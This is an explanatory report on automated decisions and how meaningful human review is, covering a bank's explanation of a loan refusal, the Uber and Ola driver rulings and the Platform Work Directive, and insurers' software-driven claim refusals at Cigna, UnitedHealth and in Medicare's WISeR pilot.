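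One way to explain her score is to divide the 8-point difference between her score and the 4% applicant's among the four inputs. Each input's share is called its contribution score. A common way to calculate these scores, called Shapley values, comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the people who produced it. The bank starts with the 4% applicant's inputs and changes them to the decorator's one at a time, recording how much each change adds to the score. It repeats this for all 24 possible orders and averages the results for each input.

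In every order, the loan size adds 2.5 points and the account age adds 0.5. The income pattern and the missed payment are harder to separate because the extra 3 points appear only when the second of them changes. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each receives 1.5 of those points. The income pattern's total is then 3 points and the missed payment's is 2.

A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change that would have led the bank to approve the loan. The table gives both kinds of explanation.

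| Input | Decorator | 4% applicant | Contribution score | Decorator's score if only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income pattern | Irregular | Steady | 3 points | 7.5%, approved |
| Loan size | £6,000 | £5,000 or less | 2.5 points | 9.5%, approved |
| Missed payment | Yes | No | 2 points | 8.5%, approved |
| Account age | Under three years | At least three years | 0.5 points | 11.5%, refused |

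If the bank reports the two largest contribution scores, its letter will give irregular income and the size of the loan as the reasons. It will leave out the missed payment on the disputed phone bill, which is the only error in the applicant's file. Correcting that error alone would have got her the loan.

A counterfactual could have revealed this, but the bank has three to choose from. If its software looks for the change that is easiest for an applicant to make, the bank will probably tell her that she could have borrowed £5,000. This is true, but that loan would be £1,000 less than the price of the van, and the explanation gives her no reason to check her credit file.

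The contribution scores also depend on which applicant the bank compares her with. If that person also has an irregular income but is otherwise like the 4% applicant, the starting score is 5.5% and her income pattern contributes nothing. The missed payment is then assigned all of the extra 3 points, so it contributes 3.5 points and becomes the main reason for the refusal.

All these explanations describe the same model correctly, but they give different reasons because they answer different questions, and the bank chooses the question. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, which gives the bank many more explanations to choose from. The Dun & Bradstreet case requires that customers can understand which of their data a firm used. This would help the decorator, because she should then learn about the missed payment wherever it ranked. A bank that takes the right to contest seriously should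 probably also tell applicants about any disputable item that would have changed the result on its own.

### Reasons and discretion in the United States

In the United States, a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not the decision was automated. The decorator could ask an American bank for reasons even if a loan officer had spent an hour on her application. The US rule avoids the awkward limit in EU law, but it does not settle which of several true reasons the bank should give.

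*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gave lenders specific guidance on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. According to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same notices and dozens of other documents. Lenders must still give reasons for refusals because the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, but they no longer have the bureau's explanation of how that duty applies to complex models.

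States can also act on bad notices. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate refusal notices that kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. But the state's main complaints were about how Earnest's models and staff made decisions.

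Earnest had allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. One model used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college. This variable may help to predict defaults, but using it means judging applicants by what other students did. The state alleged that, for one product, using the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

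That last practice needed no machine learning. The ICO might not even class a fixed yes-or-no rule of this kind as an automated decision. The rule could still be discriminatory, so a lender that reviews only its predictive models may miss some of its legal risk.

The state alleged that Earnest's staff assessed loans arbitrarily, and that the company trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Training on such decisions can make an inconsistent practice consistent without improving it. The decorator's bank trained its model on whether past borrowers repaid, but a model trained on officers' past approvals learns which applicants the officers favoured, whether or not those applicants were good risks.

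The settlement resolved these allegations without a trial. The attorney general's announcement does not include the number of applicants Earnest wrongly refused or the size of the racial differences. It is better evidence of what a state expects from a lender than of how much harm Earnest caused. Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, maintain written policies on its use of AI, set up a detailed governance structure and report regularly on its compliance.

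The SCHUFA judgment gives European lenders a reason to let officers depart from scores, but the Earnest case suggests that officers also need criteria for doing so. If one officer forgives a missed payment because the applicant broke her wrist and another refuses someone in the same position, the lender would struggle to defend the difference, even though both officers exercised judgment. Recording the reasons for each override would at least let the lender find such differences and decide which officer was right.

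### Federal fair-lending rules in 2026

Massachusetts relied on both state and federal law, and the federal part has since become weaker. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for an unjustified practice with a discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but the CFPB removed the effects test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April that took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the regulation as now stating that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

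Two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in May together with the companies BLDS and SolasAI. They argue that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB therefore had no power to rule them out. BLDS and SolasAI help lenders detect and reduce bias in their models, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule.

Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule while the case continues, and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. According to the publication, the losing side will likely appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

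Lenders that stop testing their models would still be taking a risk. The Supreme Court has interpreted a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, as allowing disparate-impact claims. *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs emphasise this contrast. A bank could face such a claim over its mortgage model but not, under Regulation B as it now stands, over a similar model for car loans. State law may still cover the car loans, as the Earnest settlement suggests, so a lender that operates in many states will probably find it simpler to test both models.

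## Uber and Ola drivers dismissed by software

Four drivers sued the ride-hailing company Uber after it accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber argued that its own staff had made the decisions, whereas SCHUFA had argued that its customers did. Because Uber could not show what its reviewers had contributed, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 that it had dismissed three of the drivers by solely automated decisions. The court ruled the same day on two related cases about drivers' data, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola.

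### What Uber said its staff did

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, describes the process Uber set out in court. Software called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances, as well as the software's information, before confirming or ruling out fraud.

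When the drivers first went to court, a spokesperson said that Uber had "only deactivated" them "after manual reviews by our specialist team", according to HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, finding that the fraud process involved meaningful human intervention, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

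The drivers saw little of this process. Each got a message saying that Uber had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

The Court of Appeal first considered how the dismissals had affected the drivers. They could no longer earn money through the app, and Uber had ended their contracts. An accusation of fraud could also endanger a taxi licence, and Uber had told one driver that it might notify the police.

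Uber did not explain to the court how the staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the organisation that brought the cases, adds that the staff worked remotely in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications or knowledge clear. In the press release's translation, the court found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

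The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber offered too little evidence of what its Krakow staff had done with the other three files, because a protocol only describes what staff should do. The court did not establish that staff ignored those files, and they may have studied every trip carefully.

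Interviewing a driver is an imperfect test of whether a reviewer used her own judgment. She can hold the interview after making up her mind, and another reviewer might use judgment to clear a driver from the trip data without speaking to him. But an interview at least lets the driver mention something missing from the data, and it leaves evidence that a court can examine.

### Who had to prove that a person decided

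In Dutch civil cases, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Applied strictly, this rule would have required the drivers to prove that nobody had exercised judgment in an office they had never seen. But a Dutch court also treats a claim as established if the other side fails to dispute it in enough detail. Only Uber could supply that detail, because it had the records.

Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, raise the question of whether the ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. "Reversed" is probably too strong. A formal reversal would have meant that Uber lost even if the evidence was evenly balanced, but Uber's evidence was weaker than that. The difference matters little to a firm preparing its defence, because either way it needs specific details about a driver's case once he plausibly claims that software dismissed him.

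Suppose the software flags a driver for nine trips in a week that ran far longer than the shortest route. A file containing two staff names, a time and the words "fraud confirmed" shows only that two people closed the case. A better file would show how Uber had trained the two reviewers to read trip data, and that they opened the nine routes and the passengers' messages. It would include their question to the driver and his answer that a bridge was shut. It would also record that the shut bridge explained six of the trips, and why the reviewers still thought the other three were fraudulent.

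Such a file would fill the gaps the court identified: the reviewers' qualifications, their influence on the outcome and their contact with the driver. The court did not publish a checklist, so a firm can't be certain any single record will be enough. In the fourth driver's case, the interview was enough, but Uber might have needed notes of it if he had denied it took place.

Sayssa (2026), in *[GDPR] Record fine* recommends logging interventions, the share of decisions that staff really reviewed, and the cases in which they overruled the software. Her employer, Dastra, sells compliance software, but the advice is sensible. Overruled decisions show that reviewers can change an outcome and sometimes do, but not that anyone considered a particular driver's case, so a firm needs both the totals and the individual files.

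### Ola's deductions and the price of each ride

The case against Ola's deductions was simpler because there was no human review to assess. In 2021 the District Court found that Ola had used an entirely automated system to deduct money from one driver's earnings, according to a Financial Times article in the AI Incident Database. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind its penalties and deductions, DP Tribune reported. It treated the deduction as a decision under Article 22, even though a deduction costs a driver much less than losing the account.

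In the 2023 appeal, the Court of Appeal ordered Ola to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles to allocate work, and ordered Uber to explain its automated pricing and allocation of rides. The court considered the fares together, as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", although a single fare has little effect on a driver.

Nobody could practically review every fare before the ride begins, so a platform that sets fares automatically must rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 or change its system.

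Drivers are now testing this in a collective action against Uber. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the 2026 summons, argues that no exception applies to Uber's automated pay and ride allocation. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The claimants commissioned the estimate, and Uber has not yet tested it in court.

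### Where the companies won

Besides winning the fourth driver's case, the companies won a legal point that may matter more in the long run. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, explains that the court read the right to an explanation narrowly. A driver can demand the logic of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. Metikoš thinks the legal text allows a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, and points out that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision.

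On the court's reading, a platform, like a lender, can reduce what it has to explain by having its staff really decide.

The court partly rejected the companies' trade secrets argument. It held that they could withhold some information but had to give the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. This seems a fair compromise, since publishing exact fraud thresholds would show dishonest drivers how to stay below them.

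### Penalties and a much larger fine

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still owed two drivers an explanation, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had supplied more information about the staff review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part. It again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model. The penalties for noncompliance had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day, with no upper limit.

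A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a far larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems temporarily closed accounts on suspicion of fraud, and closed others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings, all without human intervention at any point.

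Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the authority has not published how many drivers were affected.

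The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling. The Dutch authority treats even a temporary suspension as a decision that a person must consider first. If the fine survives, it will settle this point, which the 2023 case left open because it concerned final dismissals.

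### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a firm automate such a decision in some cases, such as when it is necessary for a contract, but the directive has no such exception. The rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees.

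The directive also closes the gap that Metikoš criticised by letting workers ask for an explanation of decisions that software supported, as well as those it made alone. When a platform uses such software to help suspend a worker, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Courts must be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, which should make it somewhat easier for future drivers to prove what happened in a distant office.

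At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. An evaluation could show, for instance, that a fraud rule mostly flags drivers who work near a large building site.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law, as Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow. None of the four countries below had finished when these sources reported on them:

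| Country | Last reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Draft law published, with key provisions expected to apply from 1 January 2027 | Szabová, August 2026 |
| Germany | No draft published, though the upper house had just asked for a bill | Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), September 2026 |
| Ireland | Work on legislation begun | Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), March 2026 |
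| Hungary | No steps taken | CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, undated |

The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country implements it, drivers must rely mainly on Article 22 and any protection national law already gives them. The directive does not cover work done in the UK, where some of the Amsterdam claimants drove.

### Suspending a dangerous driver quickly

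Platforms can object that a rule requiring a person to decide puts passengers at risk. If a passenger reports an assault at midnight, the driver should not be able to accept another ride while the report waits in a queue until morning.

The directive allows a platform to suspend a driver quickly, provided that a person orders it. It does not require the platform to interview the driver or finish its investigation first. An employee on night duty could read the report, suspend the account within minutes and leave a colleague to hear the driver's side the next day. If a platform received 600 such reports a day and each took five minutes, it would need 50 hours of staff time a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts, which a large platform can afford.

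The objection is also weak for most of the conduct behind the Dutch fine. A suspected detour costs a passenger money but seldom puts anyone in danger, and low ratings build up over many rides, so Uber had time to have a person review these cases.

The case for automatic blocking is stronger when even a few minutes matter, such as when software detects that a stranger may be using a driver's account. Blocking the account while an employee checks would be the safest response for passengers. But the directive covers restrictions as well as suspensions and makes no exception for emergencies, so even a ten-minute block may be unlawful. A platform could reduce the problem by sending these alerts to staff on duty around the clock. National lawmakers or courts may still have to decide whether a very short pause counts as a restriction.

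### Protecting reviewers who disagree with the software

A reviewer on night duty may find it safer to suspend every driver. If she reinstates a driver who later hurts a passenger, her manager will know she made the decision. But an innocent driver she suspends may go to work for another platform, and nobody will trace the mistake to her.

The directive requires people who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The ICO's five criteria for meaningful involvement include authority to change the outcome but not this protection, and that authority is of little use to a reviewer who expects to lose her job for using it.

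The protection will probably be hard to enforce. Imagine that one reviewer overturns 20% of fraud flags while her colleagues overturn 3%, and her manager gives her a poor appraisal. He could say that she was careless, she could say that he was punishing her for overriding the software, and the override rates would fit either explanation. To find out who is right, the platform would have to give a sample of her files and her colleagues' files to someone who doesn't know what they decided. If that person agrees with her overrides, the platform should worry that her colleagues are upholding flags they should overturn.

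## Health insurers' use of software to refuse claims

Uber could not show what its reviewers had contributed to a dismissal, and American health insurers face the same difficulty, though their reviewers are better qualified. In many US states, a doctor who works for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the refusal usually carries a doctor's signature. Disputes over software at Cigna and UnitedHealth concern how much that signature proves. In a government pilot that began in January 2026, the companies whose clinicians sign the refusals also earn money from them.

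### Cigna's batches of fifty

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed certain tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. If a bill for a listed test or procedure gave a different diagnosis, software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said that the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening any patient's file. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

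PxDx did not need machine learning, and it formally had a human in the loop because a doctor had to approve every refusal. The doctors had the competence and authority to withhold approval, but they lacked information about the patient and had almost no time.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain. A blood test confirmed that he was short of vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer found the test justified seven months after he had it, and Cigna paid.

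Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That is fair, although a patient who receives an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. Cigna's claim about speeding up payment is harder to accept, because a former Cigna executive said the company had paid all these claims before PxDx, and a system that only sped up payment would not have produced hundreds of thousands of refusals.

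Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. If PxDx's list is medically sound, a doctor has in a sense exercised judgment once for everyone. But the list can't allow for an unusual patient, and former Cigna doctors said the claims that reached them lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

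Cigna's figures show why it did not pay for individual reviews. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. It went on to add the test. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, reviewing the 17,800 claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, so paying them all would have been cheaper. Requiring insurers to review every refusal properly may therefore in practice force them to pay most claims for cheap treatments.

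### Did the doctors have time to read the files?

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents that ProPublica obtained. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each refusal had taken five minutes.

A regulator can do a similar check without knowing how long anyone spent. The most time a reviewer could have given each file, on average, is:

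time per file = number of reviewers × hours each worked ÷ number of files

ProPublica published the totals for three medical directors in the first two months of 2022. The table assumes that each worked 40 eight-hour days (320 hours) and did nothing but sign PxDx refusals.

| Medical director | Refusals in two months | Most time available for each | Doctors needed at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
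| First | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | About 32 |
| Second | 80,000 | 14.4 seconds | About 21 |
| Third | 63,000 | 18.3 seconds | About 16 |

Even if the first director had worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, she would have had less than half a minute per claim.

A few seconds can be enough to refuse a claim for a billing error, such as a duplicate bill. But Cigna refused the PxDx claims on medical grounds, and a doctor can't judge whether a patient needed a test without knowing something about the patient.

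The calculation can show that reviewers had too little time, but not that they used the time they had. A doctor with 20 minutes available may still sign after 20 seconds. To check this, a regulator would need computer logs that record when the reviewer opened each file, which pages she read and when she signed. The totals are much easier to get, because an insurer already holds them in its claims and payroll records. Cigna even sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. A regulator can use the totals to decide where the logs are worth examining.

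### UnitedHealth's estimate of when patients should go home

The dispute at UnitedHealth is about whether staff were free to disagree with software. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to the government-run version.

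The families of two members who had died sued in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they claim that UnitedHealth and naviHealth breached the members' insurance agreements by using nH Predict to deny care. The families say the companies used the tool to override the members' own physicians.

They sued after an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had practically no room for judgment. If it applied to an average across many patients, an employee could give a patient with an infected wound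 three more days only by cutting three days from other patients' stays.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that it guides providers and families on what help a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. Even if this is formally true, the families could still have a strong case, because an employee who applies the official criteria but expects a poor appraisal if a stay exceeds the estimate has a reason to find that the criteria are no longer met. The useful evidence would be staff appraisals, any discipline for missing the goal, and how often coverage ended on or near the projected day.

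The families suing UnitedHealth can now get some of the company's documents. In February 2025 the judge let part of their case continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He later refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into stages. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the families' document requests, wholly or partly, in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, interprets the order as a sign that courts may make insurers disclose how their AI tools for coverage decisions work.

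The court has not decided whether nH Predict made the decisions, and a verdict is still far off. It had not yet certified the case as a class action when its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on certification. The families also say that members paid too much for insurance that did not work as promised. In August, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved.

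### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. Even if the figure is right, it covers only appealed refusals, so it does not mean that the nH Predict software was wrong 90% of the time.

PBS News Hour reported that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Those figures are not specific to UnitedHealth or to nursing care. When patients appeal so few refusals, the reversal rate doesn't show how often the insurer was wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, patients appeal 20, and 18 of the appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate across all refusals could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every other refusal was correct, to 99.98%, if every other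 refusal was wrong.

Patients who appeal also differ from those who don't. Those with the clearest cases and the most helpful doctors may be more likely to appeal, which would make the software look worse than it is. But a frail patient with a strong case may go home when her coverage ends because she can't afford to stay, and her case is then missing from the figures. Some appeals succeed because the patient's doctor sends a missing document, so the original refusal may have been reasonable given what the insurer had. The figures also depend on the stage of appeal at which refusals are judged. The refusal of van Terheyden's claim would count as correct after his first appeal and as a mistake after his second.

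An insurer that expects few appeals also has less reason to be careful. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. As with rejected job applicants, an independent review of a random sample would measure error better than counting appeals would.

### What the newer rules require of clinicians

Rules on medical review already existed when Cigna used PxDx. Maryland required insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating a case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". The newer rules are more specific about what the reviewer must consider and what software may do.

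Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance on how the rules apply to software. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in care, but it can't end coverage because of the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

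CMS enforces its rules on these plans partly through audits, which it describes in *Medicare Parts C and D Program Audit Protocols and Data Requests*. When an insurer stops covering a nursing-home stay, persuasive evidence of human judgment would be an assessment made shortly before coverage ended and a reason based on it, such as that the patient could now climb stairs safely. A letter that gave only a standard phrase and a date matching the software's estimate would suggest a lack of human judgment.

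California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets state-regulated insurers use software to help with a review, but only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The software must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. If PxDx never used the patient's records, as the former doctors described, it would not meet this requirement. State regulators may inspect the software in an audit or compliance review.

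Other states have followed with laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026:

- Texas bars software from making a refusal "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner may inspect a reviewing company's use of such software at any time.
- Maryland has rules similar to California's, and insurers must also report regularly on whether software played a part in their refusals.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

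Arizona's law comes closest to describing what Cigna's directors allegedly failed to do. California and Texas give regulators clearer access to the software, but regulators could tell whether a doctor had used her own judgment only from her notes and the logs of her review. The Texas wording is also unclear about software that only picks out claims for a doctor to refuse, since such software arguably makes part of the decision to refuse them.

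State laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to the many employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

### A pilot that pays for refusals

Traditional, government-run Medicare seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. That changed in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, where CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, one technology company uses AI and its own clinicians to review requests.

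Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company should normally answer within three days. It may approve the request without a clinician, but a clinician must review the request before the company refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. She can also treat the patient without sending a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

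The company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, it gets a quarter of what Medicare would typically have spent, minus a discount for the savings that older checks already achieved. CMS then multiplies the result by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score. If a treatment typically costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a refusal that stands earns the company $450 with a high quality score and $405 with the worst possible score.

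The contractors that usually process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing by refusing. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from those contractors to the technology companies. It concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating the pilot before the notice took effect. GAO found that the companies' methods and pay could affect the results, but it did not find that they were refusing wrongly.

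### Whether a clinician's signature is enough

When it announced the pilot, CMS (2025) promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. The agency audits the companies' decisions. It pays the company only once per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and the company bears the cost of each new review. If a resubmission or appeal succeeds, the company loses its payment.

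These safeguards reduce the reward for a wrongful refusal but don't remove it. Suppose that each refusal the company reverses after a resubmission costs it $100. With a good quality score, each refusal that stands earns it $450, so refusing doubtful requests is profitable unless the company reverses at least 82% of the refusals. With the worst quality score, the threshold is 80%. The company therefore profits when a doctor is too busy to resubmit, whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

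The exemption rules create a smaller incentive of the same kind. A doctor who makes at least ten requests and has 90% approved can be excused from further review, and the company can earn nothing from her requests once she is exempt. If she makes ten requests, she still qualifies with one refusal, but not if two refusals stand.

A conscientious clinician can stop a plainly wrong refusal. But her employer decides how many files she gets, which ones the software presents as likely refusals, how to appraise her work and whether to hire a second clinician. The participant guide sets no minimum time per file. She may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to software. Requiring her signature could offset the insurer's financial motive to refuse claims only if someone without that motive controlled at least some of these conditions, or checked enough of her refusals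 to make wrongful ones expensive for the insurer.

CMS has stronger powers than the quality score. It can withhold all payments or remove a company from the pilot, and its audits could make these threats credible. It could also penalize each mistake more heavily. If CMS audited one refusal in 50 at random and charged the company 50 times its payment for each wrongful one it found, a wrongful refusal would earn the company nothing on average. Paying companies for each review, whatever the result, would be simpler but would give them less reason to look for waste.

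That would be a loss if the pilot is finding much waste. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal officials believe prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. CMS has cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste.

### WISeR's first results

Use of the treatments fell quickly. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and use of the other treatments was nearly 20% lower (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers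 can't yet say whether the treatments patients didn't receive were wasteful or necessary.

Some of the fall may have come from doctors who stopped proposing these treatments. One of the researchers, Michael Barnett, thinks doctors may be adapting rapidly to the new system. When a doctor does not propose a treatment, the company has nothing to refuse and no clinician reviews the case, so the required signature does not protect the patient.

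The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records by suing CMS. It reports that two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. If each review took 20 minutes, 20,000 refusals would take about 6,700 hours, or 14 clinicians working full time for three months. Two companies could easily employ that many, so these figures, unlike Cigna's, do not suggest that review was impossible. CMS could check by asking how many clinicians the companies had and what other work those clinicians were doing.

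Figures from Texas raise more doubt about the quality of the first review. AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, says that EFF's lawsuit cites a Washington Post analysis in which 62% of Texas requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. The approval rate in Medicare Advantage was 92% nationally. On the Texas figures, the later review approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first. If those 38 were refusals already sent to doctors, a clinician should have reviewed them before they went out, and that review would have missed many that qualified for approval. But doctors may have supplied missing paperwork before the later review, or the 62% may count only what the software approved before any clinician looked.

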